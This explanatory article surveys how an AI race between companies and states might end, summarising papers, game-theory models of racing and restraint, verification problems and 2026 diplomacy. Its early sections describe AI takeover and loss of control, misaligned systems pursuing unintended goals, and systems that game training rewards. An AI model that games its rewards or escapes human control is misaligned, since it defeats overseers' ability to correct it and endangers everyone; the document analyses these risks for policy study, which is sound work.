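# How a race to build advanced AI could end in AI takeover, dominance by the winner, or conflict no one controls

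## What an AI race is and the three ways it could end

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to reach some level of artificial intelligence before their rivals do, and change their behaviour because of it. Companies and states compete over most technologies, but the word "race" fits only when a competitor spends more, shares less or tests less than it would without rivals. Several researchers argue that such a race could end with AI systems taking lasting control from people, the winner dominating everyone else, or a war or a situation that no one directs.

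Most contestants say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in terms of jobs, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to forbid AGI, prefers a definition based on danger. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he takes the letters to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the risk lies in systems with a high degree of all three. Superintelligence would go beyond AGI, far exceeding people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it could be "as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice".

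### Companies and states

People speak of two AI races. In the company race, a handful of American firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for customers and investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay critical of the industry, notes that Anthropic advertised a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion (the revenue on offer if it captured every possible sale) as it prepared to list on the stock market. Aguirre's reasoning for figures like this is that AGI could replace workers one for one, and labour costs make up a substantial part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion a year.

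The state race is between the United States and China. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI balance of power*, counted forty notable American models in 2024, fifteen Chinese and three European. It reported that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15 per cent. The two countries are competing for military and political power. According to Aguirre, officials fear that the first country to build AGI could gain an advantage no one else could overcome. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

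The two races differ most in who could stop them. A government can order its own companies to slow down, but no authority can order both the United States and China to do so, so ending their race would take an agreement that each trusted the other to keep. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately, since no company or country wanted to slow down alone. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea over nine hours on a single Saturday.

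So rival firms could at least agree in public that they should all go slower, but competition with China still limited how much slower they could go. In a second essay in November, Amodei maintained that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. He argues that the American lead over China is far shorter than that, so a purely domestic slowdown cannot be enough.

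Companies also invoke the race between states as they compete with each other. Aguirre accuses them of using it to fend off regulation, and gives Meta as an example. Meta has argued that America must cement its technological lead and that the company should help by releasing its most powerful systems openly, but open release also gives those systems to America's rivals.

Whether the state race is real remains in dispute. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they do not see China, at least in public, talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and calls the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Washington's conduct is mixed, since it has let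 Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state magazine, also rejected the race metaphor in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), though a denial in state media is poor evidence of what a government plans.

These doubts are serious, but they don't eliminate the problem. A government that cuts corners because it believes a rival is racing is already acting like a racer, even if the rival isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to join a race because American politicians have said it is already in one.

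### Why a lead might matter so much

In most industries, competitors catch up with a leading company within a few years. People who expect something more drastic from AI usually start from the idea of an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that could follow once AI does AI research. Better systems would speed up the research that produces still better systems, and a lead of a few months could become too large to close. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by AI company employees, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Sceptics answer that even good ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything, and that this would slow the whole process.

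An explosion of this kind is the usual route to a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and to keep doing so. The belief that the first builder of sufficiently advanced AI will gain this advantage is common, and *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two demanding requirements for a slightly narrower notion, a decisive military advantage. The gain in military capability would have to come as a sudden leap, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear-armed enemy could no longer credibly threaten to strike back.

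All of this assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Rendall and colleagues explain that, in training, developers reward behaviour that only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even when a system behaves as intended, developers can't tell from its behaviour which goals it has, because many different goals could produce the same behaviour. If misaligned systems became powerful enough to hold lasting control in place of people, the result would be an AI takeover, which many authors call "loss of control".

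### One race, several endings

Nearly all authors who list the possible endings include war and AI takeover, but they disagree about the other endings and about how the endings relate to one another.

Katzke and Futerman address Americans who want the United States to race. They accept the racers' premises that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. China and Russia would therefore have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, because afterwards they could no longer deter the United States. If the United States gets past that danger, it must control a system that can, by assumption, overpower any army, and that its engineers built in a hurry. If it manages that too, the few people in command of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country has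 over its rivals. In their account, a country wins the race only if it avoids war, loss of control and concentration of power at home.

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Alex Amadori and co-authors expect superpowers to put state money and state security behind the race, which then ends in one of three ways: a winner gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone; AI escapes control and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power; or laggards attack the leader and start a major war. Rendall and colleagues name three risks for a country that races: being overtaken, triggering a war, and losing control of AI.

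Aguirre describes four ways a race could end. An agreement or an outside force could stop it, one party could win and stop the others, the racers could destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several of them could keep going and reach superintelligence at about the same time. An online forum post, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, sorts the endings by how power is distributed afterwards. In a unipolar outcome, one nation uses a decisive strategic advantage to steer the future. In a multipolar outcome, no nation has such an advantage until at least the end of this century. In an existential catastrophe, humanity is destroyed or loses its power.

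| Source | Endings or dangers listed | Does the winner's own dominance count as a danger? | Can several powers stay in balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | War; loss of control; concentration of power at home | Yes, even if the winner is a democracy | Yes, if progress is gradual or rivals verifiably hold back |
| *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* | Dominance by one actor; extinction or disempowerment; major-power war | Yes for everyone else, including the winner's allies | No, once AI automates AI research |
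| Rendall and colleagues | Being overtaken; war; loss of control | Mentioned, but not among the three risks | Left open |
| Aguirre | Race stopped; one winner; mutual destruction; several reach superintelligence | Yes, though he doubts that anyone can win | No, unless the race stops |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Unipolar; multipolar; existential catastrophe | A risk, but separate from catastrophe | Yes, with a probability of about 25 per cent |

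Much of the disagreement about dominance comes from whose position an author considers. "Being overtaken" is a danger as seen from Washington, and it leaves out what an American victory would mean for anyone else. Rendall and colleagues do say elsewhere in the paper that an American monopoly could empower "internal dictators", in an argument against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to compete fiercely and use its lead to make time for safety work. Amadori and co-authors consider middle powers, countries with little chance of building superintelligence themselves. Such a country could back a superpower and hope it wins, which they call the "Vassal's Wager". Even if the superpower wins, its ally has no recourse against anything it then decides to do. A list of dangers seems stronger if it includes dominance by any winner, including one's own country.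 If dominance by a rival is a danger because no one could check the rival, the same holds for any winner.

Aguirre makes a different objection. He argues that to win, a country must not only build AGI first but also stop everyone else from building it. The others would see this coming and try to steal or destroy the system. The second outcome, dominance by the winner, would therefore give way to war before the winner could benefit from it.

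The sharpest disagreement is over whether a balance of power could hold. The forum post offers several stories in which it does. Nuclear powers might pool their AI work in a single inspected data centre, or keep one another at similar strength by threatening sabotage until they can sign a treaty. The post's author thinks the leading project has a 2/3 chance of attempting dominance and would avoid catastrophe in 1/4 of those attempts, so dominance without catastrophe has a probability of about 17 per cent. The project has a 1/3 chance of aiming for a multipolar outcome and would avoid catastrophe 3/4 of the time, which adds 25 per cent. The remaining 58 per cent is catastrophe. These are one person's guesses, with no model or data behind them, and the categories overlap a little, since one of the "multipolar" stories has a nation win a decisive strategic advantage and then give it up. The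 comparison between the two plans is more useful than the exact figures. The author thinks the leading project is more likely to try for dominance, and that this plan is far more likely to end in disaster.

Amadori and co-authors think such a balance is impossible on the path they model, because the side with the best AI would also improve its AI fastest, so the gap could only widen. Aguirre thinks rivals could stay level for a while, but that they would either lose control of their systems or face one another as enemies with extremely powerful weapons, which to him "looks like war again". Katzke and Futerman point out that gradual progress would probably leave rivals roughly level, with no decisive prize to race for. Whether a balance could last therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves itself, which also helps determine which of the other endings happens.

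### Who ends up in control

In an AI takeover, no contestant wins, not even the one that built the system. Rendall and colleagues write that states now live in what international relations scholars call anarchy, with no ruler above them, and that a superintelligence that escaped control could become that ruler.

In the dominance ending the formal winner is a state, but the people who command the system matter more. Katzke and Futerman suggest that one company, a project leader or a part of the national security establishment could be in command, and that any of them would find a coup far easier than before. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in January 2026 Amodei ranked AI companies, his own industry, as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments because they run large data centres, know best how to use the models and reach tens or hundreds of millions of people.

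War leaves nobody in particular in control. The forum post does not count a global nuclear war as an ending, because it might set civilisation back by decades or centuries, after which the survivors would probably face the same choice again. Amadori and co-authors do list it as an outcome, though the distinction would make no practical difference to the people living through it.

Governments and companies in a close race can also lose control without a war. Each hands more decisions to AI to avoid falling behind the others, until none of them is in control. Aguirre describes this as giving control to AI, rather than AI taking it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, lists gradual human displacement in decision making separately from both war and global tyranny. This process could end in an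 AI takeover even if no AI system ever rebelled.

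## Why rivals race, and whether they could agree to stop

Companies and governments may race even when they know it is dangerous, because none of them controls what its rivals do. Researchers usually analyse such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They give each player a number, or payoff, for every outcome. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Such an outcome is stable but may be bad for everyone.

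The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, developed in 1950. Police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both betray. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a nuclear version. A country loses 1 point by building the bomb, but if it is the only one to build, it takes 2 points from its rival, so it ends up with 1 and the rival with −2. If both build, neither can take points from the other, and each ends up with −1. Each country therefore does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built.

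If the AI race works like this, a promise to stop is worth little unless someone can punish whoever breaks it. Otherwise, convincing each side that the other will stop too might be enough.

### When racing pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race using four quantities. Two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which is faster because it takes resources away from reducing risk. One country builds AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other receives B, which is also positive because it can still adopt the technology. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is between zero and one half. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by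 c, which represents the harm from loss of control, misuse by people who want new weapons of mass destruction, and war between great powers.

Suppose that the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and in return it pays c. Accelerating is therefore worth it when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival accelerates, both countries will bear c whatever the first country does, so c doesn't affect its decision. Accelerating still improves its chance of being first, so in this model a country always accelerates when its rival does.

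If the inequality holds, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the gain from racing, the game has two equilibria, one in which both countries keep to the baseline and one in which both accelerate. Both countries prefer the baseline, so the problem is one of coordination.

For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If the cost is 1, both countries race. If the cost is 3, restraint becomes stable, but a country that expects its rival to race will still race.

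The result assumes that speed brings danger, which not everyone accepts. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the countries' strategies might change if speed and risk were unrelated. They add that a laggard might gain more by learning from the leader's efforts than the leader gained by being first, which would greatly reduce the reason to hurry.

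### When restraint could hold

Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They give each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. (Their printed table appears to have these last two numbers the wrong way round. As printed, holding back would be the best choice even against a racer, which contradicts their text, so the order here is the corrected one.)

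| What happens | Payoff to a state in the RAND model | RAND example, c = 1 | RAND example, c = 3 | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| It races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Only when c is 1 does racing alone pay better than mutual restraint, which is the temptation that defines a prisoner's dilemma.

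The two papers also mean different things by restraint. In the RAND model someone always builds AGI, and restraint only makes it safer, so a restrained country still has an even chance of coming second. For Katzke and Futerman, restraint means that neither state builds superintelligence and neither has to fear the other's. That is a large part of why restraint is worth so much more in their game, but it also makes agreement much harder, since the two states would have to keep their promise for as long as superintelligence remained possible.

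A country needs very little trust in its rival to justify holding back under their payoffs. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better once q passes one ninth, or about 11 per cent. In the RAND example with a cost of 3, a country would need to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. The required level of trust falls as a country's fear of catastrophe grows relative to what it could gain by racing.

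Katzke and Futerman also explain how a government could rationally build something that it thinks might kill everyone. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that puts its own state's survival first considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad. It therefore builds, because building carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster and waiting carries a 20 per cent chance.

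For humanity as a whole, waiting looks much safer than building. If China also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the risk of catastrophe for everyone would be 2 per cent if Washington waited and 10 per cent if it built. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned this way about whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, and said he would rather accept Nazi rule than run that risk. Even on the selfish calculation, waiting would be the better choice for Washington if inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent.

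*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate how much worse than defeat a catastrophe would have to seem before states stopped racing of their own accord. On its scale, a safe victory is worth 1, defeat in a winner-takes-all race is worth 0, and catastrophe is worth −C. A state that pauses creates no risk of its own, while a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for equally capable rivals with little uncertainty about the technology. Both states race if C is below about 1.6, the point at which catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where a mutual pause is stable but each state would race if it expected its rival to. Above about 8.9, a state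 should pause even if its rival races.

Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the outcome. The thresholds also fall if the winner takes less than everything. If one state has a clear lead, it may prefer to pause, but the laggard may race because it sees a chance to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as a worse outcome than they used to. They cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But according to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive in early 2025 aimed to dismiss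 most of the federal employees who worked on AI, including those who worked on safety.

A more pessimistic argument is that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether rivals deploy AGI. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies players who are already in a race and must choose when to deploy. The winner takes nearly everything, and a failure by either player ruins both. Waiting does not protect a player from the rival's failure, so the harm from ruin cancels out of the decision. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". A larger possible catastrophe widens this region, because players still deploy in the same conditions but expect a loss in more of them. A short version of the argument, published by the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, is that nobody in a normal market would build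 a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but a state might if the prize were the world and its rival were about to build the same thing.

Tan contrasts this with the RAND model, which describes the choice before a race begins. But in the RAND model too, the harm from a catastrophe stops affecting the choice once the rival accelerates. Both assume that a state's own haste adds nothing to the danger its rival has already created. This seems too strong, because either of two hurried projects can fail, and Abraham and colleagues admit that the game would change if a second racer increased the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a state that fears catastrophe enough can sensibly pause even if its rival races.

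Abraham and colleagues also considered a contest that runs in rounds until AGI arrives, with ordinary profits from AI in the meantime. In the example with a cost of 1, racing alone brings a net gain of 1. Suppose each country sticks to its choice. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as steady development earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 1 more. The countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. That threat can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only while there are likely to be many rounds left to carry it out. An agreement is therefore easier to reach while AGI still seems far away.

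*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a grimmer position. In its opening game, the United States and China sabotage each other, even though they would enjoy the most economic growth if they cooperated. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Abraham and colleagues also find that shared risks bring rivals together, but in their model repeated play can help.

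### Is there a race between states at all?

These models all assume two states that already want to be first, and there is plenty of evidence that the United States does. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, traces the policy to 2021 and 2022, when a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became a concern about China in particular. In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping export controls to slow China down.

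The evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence is much weaker. China has declared that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a country can lead in AI by using it widely in factories, hospitals and offices. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used it to argue against a moratorium. But a company's roadmap is only indirect evidence of the government's plans.

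Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying behind the story of a race comes from the technology industry. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had already considered how talk of a race might encourage people to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict.

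A story that rivals are racing could start a race if the states are in a trust dilemma. In that case both prefer mutual restraint, but they will race if each becomes sure enough that the other is racing, even if both are mistaken. In a prisoner's dilemma the story would hardly matter, because both states would race whatever they believed about each other. Anyone who warns that the story is dangerous is therefore assuming that the AI race is a trust dilemma and can still be avoided.

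Chip sales to China have divided the American AI industry. Axios reported in 2025 that the Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips there in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Amodei said that this was "mortgaging our future", while Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, wanted to keep controls on the most advanced chips but get other countries to build on American technology. A government that expected the winner of the race to take everything would be unlikely to let its companies sell chips to its main rival for a share of the revenue. The United States seems to be competing hard for a general lead in AI, and only some of its politicians and companies treat superintelligence as the goal.

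### Could they verify an agreement?

If the contest is a trust dilemma, an agreement needs enough evidence to keep each side confident that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites and other intelligence tools could find from abroad. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls inside the chips themselves could add to the evidence. They also doubt that a treaty would need military enforcement, such as the airstrikes on rogue data centres proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants to halt AI development. They think the prospect of a new race would be enough to deter cheating.

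Arms control has a poor record, though. The main explanation, which Katzke and Futerman discuss, is that inspectors who see enough to confirm a country's compliance may also see enough to threaten its security, so states often prefer an arms race. Treaties work best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman believe that superintelligence is different, because a project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI work and no economy depends on it yet.

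That argument has become weaker since they made it in 2024. It relies on the project being large, and they concede in a footnote that better algorithms could allow a much smaller one to succeed. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the computing power used to train public models, they would have great trouble judging a secret project from the size of its data centre. Kaplan added that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so monitoring data centres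 would still be useful. But inspectors would need to know what the computers were doing as well as how many there were.

Rendall and colleagues are doubtful about the long run for a similar reason. They expect better algorithms to eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement between the two leading powers might then buy time, but it couldn't prevent superintelligence permanently.

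### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also give a laggard a reason to stay out of the race. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager propose a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries give up nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear power, some of it from the IAEA, a UN agency. Stafford and Trager write that only nine of the roughly 40 countries capable of building nuclear weapons have done so, although alliances and other pressures also played a part.

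In the model, two states do research in successive periods. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits, until at some unknown point a discovery turns out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. While the pact holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets a free, steady supply of tested technology, and both suffer fewer accidents.

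A leader could not secure the same agreement with money. If it paid a laggard in instalments to stay out, it could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse. If it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

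Whether a deal can work depends on how far behind the laggard is and how much ordinary AI discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If they are worth more, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and a deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example that Stafford and Trager calculate, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race and try to overtake. At two discoveries behind, both sides accept the pact. At three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no deal works at any gap. Stafford and Trager also find that such deals can survive even when neither side can perfectly monitor the other, partly because large-scale cheating would mean hiring people and buying equipment that others would notice.

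The bargain is weak because the laggard agrees that its rival will reach transformative AI first, with no protection against whatever the rival does next. A country might accept that if the loss were limited, but few would if they expected the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. American policy has also moved in the opposite direction since 2022, with export controls designed to keep technology from China.

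Tan instead suggests that developers share part of the winnings, or face liability for unsafe deployment equal to twice the loss a catastrophe would cause each player, which is the total loss in a two-player game. Either measure could remove the reason to deploy too early. Courts could impose liability on companies, but no court could impose it on both the United States and China. Nobody could enforce liability after an extinction either, though Tan replies that it works by deterring people beforehand.

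Sharing safety research requires less trust than any of these schemes. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the RAND model, however, if better safety methods reduce c without reducing the prize, the inequality is more likely to hold, and two countries that had reason to hold back may start to race. Their systems would be safer, so sharing the research could still be worthwhile, but safety research alone does not make it easier to agree to slow down.

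### The talks of 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A shared account of accidents could make the dangers of racing seem more real to both sides. Tan doubts that this would be enough, and expects the race to continue even after disasters short of extinction, because the winner would still take everything.

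Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* in December that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Even a written agreement would limit only how armies use AI, leaving both countries free to build more powerful systems. It would also be very hard to check, since a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether an officer or a program gave an order.

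## How competition lowers safety: the formal models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how teams that cannot agree to slow down decide how careful to be while they race. Several later researchers have extended the model. Each team understands the danger and acts rationally, taking only the risks that are worth taking from its own point of view, but the chance of disaster can still be very high.

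### The race to the precipice

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because their AI is never used.

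A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The number e, called enmity, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead of it. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Skipping precautions helps a team more when μ, the maximum capability, is small. A team that gives up all its precautions adds 1 to its score. That seldom changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, the team beats any fully careful rival.

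In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A company may be in roughly this position if it knows how many chips and researchers it has but not how hard the AI will be to build. All teams then face the same choice and pick the same safety level in equilibrium, so each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so turning a loss into a win gains it se. The average gain from the shortcut is therefore εse/μ. The cost falls in the races that the team would have won anyway, a share 1/n of the total, where its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The average cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost must be equal:

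se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, greater enmity or more teams make each team less careful, and a larger μ makes them more careful.

In the second version, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It chooses a safety level of s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more precautions because they expect to win anyway, while less capable teams take more risk to improve their chances.

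In the third version, every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and only the top two teams matter. The leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at exactly Δ/e, or at the maximum of 1 if Δ is at least e.

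With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the first formula gives complete safety and no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the formula becomes s = x/2. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability, capped at 1. This averages 7/12, so the risk is 5/12. The table gives the risk of disaster for this case and two others, all with μ = 2.

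| Contest | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Nobody can measure μ or e for a real race, so the percentages are not forecasts. But in the model, halving enmity cuts the risk of disaster by almost half wherever there is any risk, and adding three teams can turn a perfectly safe race into one that ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time.

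### Why knowing more can be worse

In every row, teams that know nothing are at least as safe as teams that know something. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where true information does harm.

With maximum enmity and μ = 2 as before, making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk, depending on the gap between the teams. If two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 and each knows only its own, the leader considers itself strong and chooses a safety of 0.95, for a 5 per cent risk. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its rival is just 0.1 behind and cuts its safety to 0.1, for a 90 per cent risk. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, a leader that knows only its own considers itself middling and runs a 40 per cent risk. With public information, it sees that it is a full point ahead and takes no risk.

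Openness therefore makes close races dangerous and lopsided races safe. Which effect is larger depends on μ and enmity. With private information, the danger comes from a weak winner, and the winner is weak only if every team is. With public information, two strong teams can also create danger if they are close. As μ grows, it becomes very unlikely that every team is weak, which favours secrecy. At μ = 10, the risk for two teams with maximum enmity is about 1 per cent with private information and about 10 per cent with public information. At low μ and low enmity, the order reverses. When both are 0.5, two teams run a risk of 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public information.

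### Luck, and how decisive a lead is

The highest score always wins in this model. In real research a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the rest of the set-up for two states but let luck into the result. If a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

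e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The number m is decisiveness, which sets how far a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. When m is 2, a lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time, and when m is 10 it wins 73 per cent of the time. As m grows without limit, the original model returns. (The uncertainty about technology in the model by Roussel and colleagues, which made states readier to pause, is the same quantity upside down.)

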